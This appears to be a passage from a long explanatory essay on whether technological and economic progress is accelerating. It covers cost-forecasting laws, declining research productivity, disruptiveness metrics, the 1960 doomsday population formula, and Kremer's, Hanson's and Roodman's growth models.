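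These gains assume that the rates hold, and Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The typical error in the logarithm is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data and K is the usual size of a shock. They found that K is larger for faster technologies, at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. With 20 years of data, a 20-year forecast for a technology improving by 10% a year would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.8. For one improving by 40%, the factor is nearly 6. The real errors are somewhat larger, because good years tend to follow good years.

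Even after a shortfall that large, the technology improving by 40% a year would improve about 150-fold. The trends are regular enough to help with planning over a decade or two, but forecast errors grow quickly after that. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

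### Moore's law and Wright's law

There are two main explanations for why costs fall exponentially, and they have different implications for how long the fall can last. In its general form, Moore's law makes the cost of a technology depend on time alone:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience, measured by the total number of units ever produced, X:

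C = B × X^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because of a relationship that the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out. Suppose total production grows exponentially, so that X = X₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's equation gives

C = B × X₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

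This is Moore's law with m = w × g. If production grows at 30% a year and w is one-third, the cost falls at 10% a year. The cost curve alone can't show whether time or experience caused the fall.

Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their database. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), used a different statistical method and also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too.

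They also tested Goddard's proposal that cost depends on how much a factory or industry produces each year, because large-scale production is cheaper. Goddard's proposal made worse short-term forecasts than the others, but not dramatically so.

The three laws' predictions differ once production stops growing. In the example above, yearly output is 30% of all past production. If output then stays constant, total production grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

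| Years after output stops growing | Total production (start = 1) | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Goddard's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| 20 | 7 | 14 | 52 | 100 |

By year 20, the cost is still falling by 10% a year under Moore's law, but by only 1.4% under Wright's. Under Wright's law, the cost would stop falling if production stopped.

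The databases contain few cases that could settle the matter, since production rarely fell. The direction of cause is also unclear. Experience may lower costs, but lower costs also attract buyers, which raises production.

Magee and colleagues provide some evidence that performance tracks time more closely than effort. Performance grew exponentially even in domains where the number of patents, one of their measures of effort, did not. But patents are a crude measure of effort, so this isn't decisive. Magee and colleagues suggest that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory.

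Kurzweil's forecasts resemble Moore's law in predicting progress by date, but his mechanism is closer to Wright's law because it relies on growing investment to sustain progress. If Wright's law is more accurate, exponential improvement requires exponential growth in production, which can't continue indefinitely because every market has a limit. Researchers at Oxford combine the two ideas by assuming that adoption follows an S-curve and that costs follow Wright's law. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) reports that their work suggests wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, close to a floor of around $35. They expect the cost of solar power to keep falling exponentially, to between $3 and $15. Even two similar energy technologies may therefore have very different amounts of improvement left.

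### Do rates rise within a technology?

Acceleration would have to appear within a single technology, or at least a single function such as storing data, so wide differences in the rate of improvement between technologies are not evidence of it.

The best evidence that rates of improvement have increased comes from information technology. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures: data storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, and the cost of each. Five of the data series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a new performance record and fitted a curve whose doubling time can shrink, stay constant or lengthen. For all six measures, the doubling time had shrunk by a statistically significant amount.

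Kurzweil was therefore right that information technology had accelerated, but the form of the acceleration is less clear. The fitted hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but the researchers found the uncertainty much too large to say when. They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of steady exponentials joined at a single break. Compared with the hyperbolic curve, the pair scored better on five of the six measures and the double exponential scored worse on four, although the differences were too small to choose between them.

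That uncertainty matters for forecasting because a single break might mean only that electronics replaced mechanical devices, as Nordhaus's figures for computing suggest. One such replacement gives no reason to expect the rate to keep rising. The researchers disliked this explanation because a model that allows one unexplained break can't rule out another. The records also end in the early 2000s, before progress in chips slowed.

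Outside information technology, the evidence for rising rates is thin:

- Solar panels improved more slowly after 1980 than before. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that the price fell by about 17% a year from 1956 to 1980, compared with 10% afterwards, though the first price was for a product with hardly any market.
- Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* reproduces charts by Koh and Magee (2008) for energy technologies, in which rates of progress were fairly consistent over time. Some of the trends were levelling off.
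- In a 2021 test described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the costs of six energy technologies tended to fall faster than either experts or extrapolation had predicted. This suggests that rates can rise, but six technologies from one heavily subsidised sector are a small sample.
- *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports faster-than-exponential growth in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over about 800 years. The energy of the projectile alone shows no such trend. The trend appears in a composite measure whose formula the researchers derived from the same data, which left them considerable freedom to find a regular pattern.

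The cost databases can't rule out slow acceleration either, because most of their records cover only 10 to 40 years. Farmer and Lafond assumed a constant average rate for each technology, and their forecast errors were about the size their model predicted. A constant rate therefore describes a few decades well, but this doesn't prove that it holds for a century. The patent study gives only a single rate for each domain, so it can't show whether improvement is accelerating.

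Adding technologies together can also create acceleration, even when each one improves at a constant rate. Suppose two capabilities start at the same level, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 40%. Their sum grows by 21.5% in the first year and almost 40% by the twentieth, because the faster one makes up more and more of the total. Adding up costs has the opposite effect. If half the cost of a solar installation falls by 10% a year and the other half by 3%, the total first falls by 6.5% a year but by only 4.3% after 20 years, because the slower half makes up most of what remains. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of solar power have fallen more slowly than those of the panels. Someone could therefore use the same underlying data to show acceleration by adding up capabilities or a slowdown by adding up costs.

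### Does the law apply only to information technology?

Kurzweil addressed technologies that improve slowly in a reply to Lanier, writing that "it is specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. He thought transport had levelled off at the top of an S-curve because communication technologies had met many of the needs that people used to travel for.

The evidence does not fit his explanation for transport well. The number of airline passengers worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, even as video calls became cheap and common. People wanted more air travel, but manufacturers did not make it faster.

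The rates fit the restriction to information technology. Four of the five fastest technologies in Farmer and Lafond's list are electronic hardware, and the fifth, sequencing, produces information. In the patent study, 201 domains are estimated to improve faster than chips, and 106 of these are in computing and communications. Magee told MIT News that the domains in this fast group are mostly based on software and algorithms. Information technology is distinguished by the speed of its improvement rather than by exponential growth, since plastics and beer also improve exponentially.

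Not all information technology keeps improving at an exponential pace. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber quote Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". They point out that he can't have meant this literally, because he knew that clock speeds had stalled. They also cite memory chips and hard drives. The capacity of memory chips doubled every 18 months for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011, and then stayed comparatively flat for some time.

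The category of information technology is also loosely defined, and in two books cited by Muehlhauser and Rieber it was a poor guide to how fast a technology improved. *Abundance* describes almost every component of medicine as "now an information technology" and therefore on an exponential path. Drug development should then have been getting rapidly cheaper, but for decades it became more expensive. *The Second Machine Age* says batteries had not improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital. Yet the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by almost 90% between 2010 and 2020, or about 20% a year.

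Limiting the claim to information technology also leaves the general claim unsupported. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process" and wrote that acceleration applies to technologies "ranging from electronic to biological". His mechanism is just as general, since aircraft engineers also use better tools to design the next aircraft, and successful aircraft attract investment. If this mechanism produces rapid growth only when the product is information, something about information must explain the difference.

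One plausible explanation for computing's much faster improvement is that its parts could be made smaller. A bit is just as useful when it takes up less space, so engineers could keep shrinking the parts that store and process it, which also made them cheaper and faster. Seats and solar panels can't shrink in the same way, because a seat has to fit a passenger and a panel can collect only the sunlight that falls on it. If so, computing's lead came from miniaturisation rather than a law of evolution, and shrinking stops helping when the parts approach the size of atoms.

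*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Kurzweil's forecast rests on technologies succeeding one another. The data already include a good deal of this succession, which answers the objection a defender could make that individual technologies are the wrong thing to count. The record for computing runs from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and a domain in the patent study can include many designs with the same function. Across those 1,757 domains, the typical estimated rate is still about 12% a year. At that rate a technology improves tenfold in 20 years, compared with 837-fold for one that keeps pace with chips.

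## Patents, papers and the yield of research

A technology's yearly rate of improvement doesn't show how many people had to work to achieve it. Several studies measure innovation per person or per researcher, and most find a decline. If they are right, each stage of progress makes the next one harder, whereas Kurzweil expects it to become easier. These studies need the same scrutiny as the milestone charts, because their results also depend on what is counted.

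### Huebner's peak in 1873

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, took his data from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used the 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century. He divided each year's events by world population and fitted the curve

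r = k₁ × P^k₂ × exp(−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − μ)]²)

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, t is the year, and k₁, k₂, k₃ and μ are constants. This is a bell curve, adjusted so that a larger population makes the peak higher and narrower.

Huebner's curve for the rate of innovation peaks in 1873 and by 2024 drops below three, the highest rate he found for the Dark Ages. He estimated from the area under the curve that humanity had reached 85% of an economic limit to technology by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

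The limit comes largely from the choice of curve. Every bell curve falls back towards zero and has a finite area, so fitting one to any data will produce a limit. Huebner compared this with a world without limits, where innovation per person should grow exponentially. His data count against that, but they don't exclude cases in between, such as a rate per person that falls for a century and then settles at a lower level.

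Multiplying his fitted rate by population gives a different impression:

| Year | Events per billion people | World population (billions) | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 36 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 23 |

Huebner's curve implies that the yearly number of innovations roughly doubled in the century after the supposed peak in 1873. Even if the rate per person fell to its Dark Ages level in 2024, as the curve projects, the world would produce slightly more innovations that year than in 1873.

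### Is it right to divide by population?

The total seems the better measure of how fast the world is changing. Inventions don't get used up, so a new vaccine is worth as much to each of eight billion people as it would be to each of one billion.

Dividing makes sense for the different question of whether inventing has become harder, but the right divisor is then the number of people trying to invent things. Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators had become a smaller share of the world's population. Huebner accepted that much of the world's population lived in poor, fast-growing countries that contributed little to new technology. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* mentions an index that takes its counts from the same book but divides them only by the population of developed countries. This index correlates with other per-head measures, so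 growth in poor countries may not explain the whole decline.

Huebner also defended dividing by population as a cautious choice. World output per person grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per person would have produced a steeper fall. But output per person seems a poor divisor, because useful inventions make people richer, and the more an invention raised output, the lower the measured rate of innovation would be for its period.

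### Who chose the 7,198 events?

In *Entering a dark age of innovation*, an article for New Scientist, Adler (2005) quotes Kurzweil as calling the list "arbitrary" and without any basis as a measure of innovation. Kurzweil has a point, but his own milestone chart rests on lists of the same kind, with far fewer events. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested to Adler that tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation would be better, and added that only some of these had grown exponentially.

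John Smart, a futurist who expects a singularity, accepted Huebner's findings but thought that progress was becoming harder to see. A modern car depends on a huge amount of computing in its design and manufacture, which nobody lists as an invention. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, it is probably minor. His measure therefore depends on what chroniclers notice, and a new machine is much easier to notice than a thousand small improvements to a factory.

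The list may also thin out near its end, because nobody in 2004 could be sure which inventions of the 1990s would matter. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) ends its count at 1999, 27 years before publication, for this reason. The same margin would remove everything after 1977 from Huebner's data. His curve had fallen from about 16 to 10 by then, so events missing from recent years probably account for less than half of the decline.

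Bunch and Hellemans also overcounted some recent events, listing 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner took this as a sign that the true decline in innovation was steeper than his curve showed. It is also a problem for his method, which he said was useful as long as the compilers applied the same standard to every period.

### Patents per head

Huebner's other measure, US patents granted to US residents per head, does not need a list. It peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, noted that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. A forum thread, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), quotes Smart's finding from newer official tables that the rate had recovered to 95%.

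The recovery continued, and in 2019 the US patent office granted more than 160,000 patents to US residents, or about 500 per million people. Huebner's chart never goes above 400. The patent trend he cited has therefore reversed, though this doesn't show that Americans became more inventive. Companies now patent software, and many file patents mainly to protect themselves in lawsuits. Patents from 1916 and 2019 aren't comparable, which weakens the evidence for the earlier decline as much as for the later recovery.

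### Eighteen times as many researchers

A stronger case for a slowdown compares measured improvements with the research that produced them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as

growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

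The best-known example from Bloom, Jones and colleagues is Moore's law. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant continuous rate of 35% a year, which doubles it every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Because growth stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The published version of their paper (2020) gives the same headline figure.

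The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. The 18-fold figure covers 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. When Bloom and colleagues counted each company's research in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the fall was 8-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues were right not to use Intel as their main example, and 8-fold seems a reasonable low estimate.

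### How growth can stay steady

Falling research productivity is compatible with steady exponential growth, as long as the number of researchers rises to compensate. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every ten years while the yield of each one halves:

| Year | Researchers | Growth per 1,000 researchers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 17.5% | 35% |
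| 20 | 4,000 | 8.75% | 35% |
| 30 | 8,000 | 4.4% | 35% |
| 40 | 16,000 | 2.2% | 35% |

A chart of the final column would be flat, and nobody looking only at transistor counts would see the other changes.

To estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers, a model has to specify why productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues suggest

growth rate = α × S × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology, α is a constant and β measures how quickly improvement gets harder. For chips they estimate β at 0.2. If S had stayed at its 1971 level, this equation implies that yearly growth would have fallen from 35% to about 9% by 2014. Transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold instead of roughly three million-fold.

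The estimated β for the US economy as a whole is above 3, so progress in chips gets harder unusually slowly. Research productivity in chips fell so far because the industry advanced so far and demand for better chips made it worth hiring ever more researchers.

An 18-fold increase in research effort was just enough to keep the doubling time of chips at two years. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending on computing. If research effort stands in for that spending, the doubling time should have fallen to about six weeks. Success did attract more research, as his feedback loop requires, but diminishing returns cancelled the acceleration he expected.

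### Crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for four US crops, using growth in yields per acre, and for three groups of diseases, using the years of life saved by lower death rates. For crops, the narrow count in the table covers only research on seeds, and the broad count adds research on crop protection. For diseases, they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications. The narrow count covers only publications on clinical trials, and the broad count covers all publications on the disease.

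| Field | Effort (narrow) | Productivity (narrow) | Effort (broad) | Productivity (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | Up 5.3-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 19-fold | Up 7.3-fold | Down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Up 11-fold | Down 3.8-fold | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Up 6.1-fold | Down 12-fold | Up 2-fold | Down 3.8-fold |
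| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Up 14-fold | Down 4.8-fold | Up 3.5-fold | Down 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Up 16-fold | Down 23-fold | Up 5.9-fold | Down 8.2-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold | Up 5.1-fold | Down 5.3-fold |

The direction is the same in 13 of the 14 comparisons, with cotton the exception. The sizes differ too much between the two counts for any of them to be taken as precise.

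The medical figures seem the weakest. Researchers may publish more papers because universities reward them for it, which would look like extra effort even if the amount of research stayed the same. The decline also wasn't continuous, since productivity in cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. It then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial to just over one in 2006. Productivity for new drugs fell fivefold from 1970 to 2014, in line with the general pattern and Eroom's law.

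### What counts as one idea?

The main objection, made by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, is that the 18-fold fall in research productivity assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year with 18 times as many researchers.

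They also found that Bloom and colleagues changed units between cases. The paper assumes that an idea brings a percentage gain in chips and crops but adds a fixed amount of life in medicine, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in roughly a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues measured them in percentages.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their subject was exponential growth. Their paper had already conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They argued that if research effort has to grow exponentially to produce even linear gains, exponential growth has certainly become harder.

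Their unit is the right one for a claim about acceleration in the strict sense. The work provides much less evidence about whether scientists have fewer good ideas than they used to, although its original title suggests that they do.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to overturn the chip result without changing the unit. Starting from the estimated 8-fold fall in research productivity, they assumed that half of semiconductor research had become irrelevant to Moore's law, that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive as talent moved into software, and that ageing companies had become half as efficient. Together these assumptions turn the fall into a twofold rise. But all three are guesses, each of which raises the estimate, and they themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed per doubling stayed constant.

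Their point that new fields can replace exhausted ones is harder to answer, because no study of a single technology can refute it. Kurzweil makes the same argument about successive S-curves. Bloom and colleagues responded with figures for the entire US economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure fell in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. So the evidence of diminishing returns is strong within established fields and weaker for technology as a whole.

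### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Other researchers have tried to measure originality from citations. In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the CD index, which assumes that a disruptive paper makes the works it built on less relevant, so later authors cite the paper without citing those works.

For each paper, the index looks at the next five years and sorts later papers into three groups: F papers cite it but none of its references, B papers cite both, and R papers cite only its references. The score is

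(F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. Scores run from −1, for work that purely consolidates earlier research, to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

Park and his co-authors found that the average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the decline was in a ratio, as with Huebner's innovations.

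The formula has a weakness when a database records no references for a paper. B and R are then zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports checking 100 such papers and 100 such patents against the original documents. It found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents had references that the databases had missed. If such errors are more common in older records, better record-keeping alone will make science look less disruptive over time. The critics concluded that these entries drive the reported decline and that researchers should exclude them.

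*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that adjusts for missing references. In that regression, papers with no recorded references score 0.69 higher than others. If the share of such papers fell from 20% to 5%, the average score would drop by about 0.10 even if science had not changed. After the adjustment, the average for 1969 is still lower than for 1945, but only by 0.013. That difference is statistically significant, but significance is easy to achieve with millions of papers, and 0.013 is very small on a scale from −1 to 1.

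The evidence available in 2026 therefore supports a much smaller decline than first reported, and its size is still unsettled. Longer reference lists also make the decline harder to estimate, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources, which lowers the paper's score.

Even a real decline in disruptiveness wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress. Shrinking the same kind of transistor for fifty years produced one of the fastest improvements on record, but it would count as consolidation on this index.

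### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a reason for diminishing returns. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would apply above all to the brain. They expected that programmers would need a deep understanding of the brain, and not just faster computers, to write software with human-level intelligence.

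Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he estimated would compress to about 50 million, so the brain's design must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one standard planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. A factor of about 1,000 came from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms.

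The argument from the genome is weak, because a short description can be very hard to interpret, as protein sequences were before AlphaFold. The planning problem is an example of fast progress in software, but Kurzweil chose it because the progress was fast.

Allen and Greaves have turned out to be mostly wrong about AI, though. Developers built today's systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without the detailed theory of the brain that the two men thought necessary. Their general claim has held up better, since a complexity brake is one plausible cause of the falling research productivity in chips and crops. Such a brake slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up, and AI systems that do research could add a great deal of effort.

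### A different list of inventions

Measured trends in innovation depend heavily on who compiles the list of innovations, as a 2026 study by Buera and colleagues shows. They used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia, more than seven times as many as Huebner used. On their list, innovations per head in the United States have risen steadily for two centuries, whereas Huebner found that US patents per head fell for most of the twentieth century. In Britain the rate of innovation has stagnated since the Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France it fell after the Second World War.

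The new list probably has its own bias. Wikipedia's editors are modern volunteers, who may find it easier to document an American invention of 1975 than a French one of 1875. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patents to test for a bias towards English-speaking countries, and found no strong one. But the comparison covers only the decades since 1960, so it can't show whether the editors treat the nineteenth and twentieth centuries alike.

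Huebner's case for decline and Kurzweil's case for acceleration are open to the same doubt, because both depend on someone's judgement of which events matter and on whether the result is expressed per year, per person or per milestone. Bloom and colleagues' work on chips and crops is less open to this doubt, because anyone can count transistors or weigh a harvest. They still had to choose a unit, but they used percentage growth, as advocates of acceleration do.

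## World population and economic output

Population and economic output are the broadest measures of growth, and they don't depend on a choice of which inventions to count. Both grew faster than exponentially over much of history, which is some of the best evidence for acceleration in the strict sense. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and the growth rate of world output stopped rising around the same time.

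### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* for the number of people in the world:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom line shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. That date is 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. It is also a Friday, which Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes as a sign that they were partly joking. When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

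Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans, because people can communicate and so cooperate against hunger and other dangers. In their formula, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. From 1960, the next three doublings would have taken about 34, 17 and 8 years.

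| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

For more than 30 years, the population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby reported this in a 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still true in 1994. The two curves crossed soon afterwards. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the formula with later data, puts the break at around 2000.

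The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. By Roodman's figures, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gave 1.7%. The real rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but by then the population was far enough above the formula's prediction to stay above it for another two decades. In the 1980s, therefore, the formula still seemed to work well if one checked only the size of the population. By 2000 the formula predicted growth of 3.7% a year, and the real rate was about 1.3%.

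World population stopped following the fitted curve because women had fewer children, about 2.2 each in recent years compared with about five in 1960. The 1960 paper said that ending population growth would require an average of just over two children per family, and it imagined a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to achieve this. Birth rates have since fallen almost to that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

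The date predicted by the formula would have stayed roughly fixed for a thousand years, whereas the date of the singularity on the milestone charts depends on who draws them. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have used the formula to predict their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between an eighth and about a quarter of the time then remaining. The forecast still failed, which suggests that even a stable date of convergence is weak evidence that a trend will last.

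### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth. A simple version has three steps:

1. A fixed amount of land produces output of A × P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is population. The constant α is below 1, because each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. When output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until output per person falls back. Population therefore settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)).
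3. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × P, where g is a constant.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = g × P ÷ (1 − α)

A population ten times as large grows at ten times the percentage rate, which is almost exactly the doomsday equation.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. By about 1500 the Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but five regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and domesticable animals.

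As countries get richer, couples tend to have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Better technology then raises incomes instead of producing more inventors, which removes the reason for the growth rate to rise. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change helps to explain how world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years even though output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

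The number of researchers kept rising after birth rates fell, because a larger share of people went into research. But Bloom and colleagues found that the extra research effort in the United States was not enough to speed up growth. The share of people in research can't rise forever, so restarting the loop would take a new source of ideas, possibly AI.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode, output grows exponentially at a steady rate, and the acceleration comes from abrupt shifts between modes. The table uses the rounded figures he later gave.

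| Mode | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | About 280-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Another shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. That range is based on only two earlier shifts, and Hanson's forecasts have depended heavily on his choice of model. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) divided growth into a slow mode, limited by people's reluctance to wait for returns, and a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. He estimated that the change to the fast mode was about a century and a half away.

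Roodman fitted a single curve to world output from 10,000 BCE, when it was $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push it up or down, as plagues and wars did. The model fits well overall, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Its median prediction is that output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

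He showed with a simple example that ordinary growth theory can produce this result. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 and produce an output of 1. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the inputs, used twice as well, give an output of 4. Reinvesting at the same rate then adds 4 to each, raising them from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and 49-fold in the third. Standard models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy gets. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

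The last 70 years fit the curve badly. World output grew about 14-fold between 1950 and 2019. Roodman estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, so the rate should have more than quadrupled. Instead, it fell from about 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) likewise finds that world output left its hyperbolic path around 1950 and later settled into exponential growth.

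Economic growth since he published is also evidence against the curve. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which implies output of about $130 trillion in 2026 and growth of more than 8% a year. Growth has averaged about 3% a year since 2019, which puts 2026 output nearer $90 trillion.

Roodman had found much of this problem himself. When he predicted each observation from the earlier ones, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and surprisingly low in all four observations since 1990. He doesn't expect infinite output, and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

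A more basic objection is that the early figures are too uncertain to distinguish a smooth curve from a few jumps. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

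Small errors in early population estimates can greatly change the growth rates. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. If the first number was actually 3 million, the growth rate between those dates more than doubles. The output series has the same problem, because its first value is just 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population history, wrote that they did "not often" pull their numbers out of the sky.

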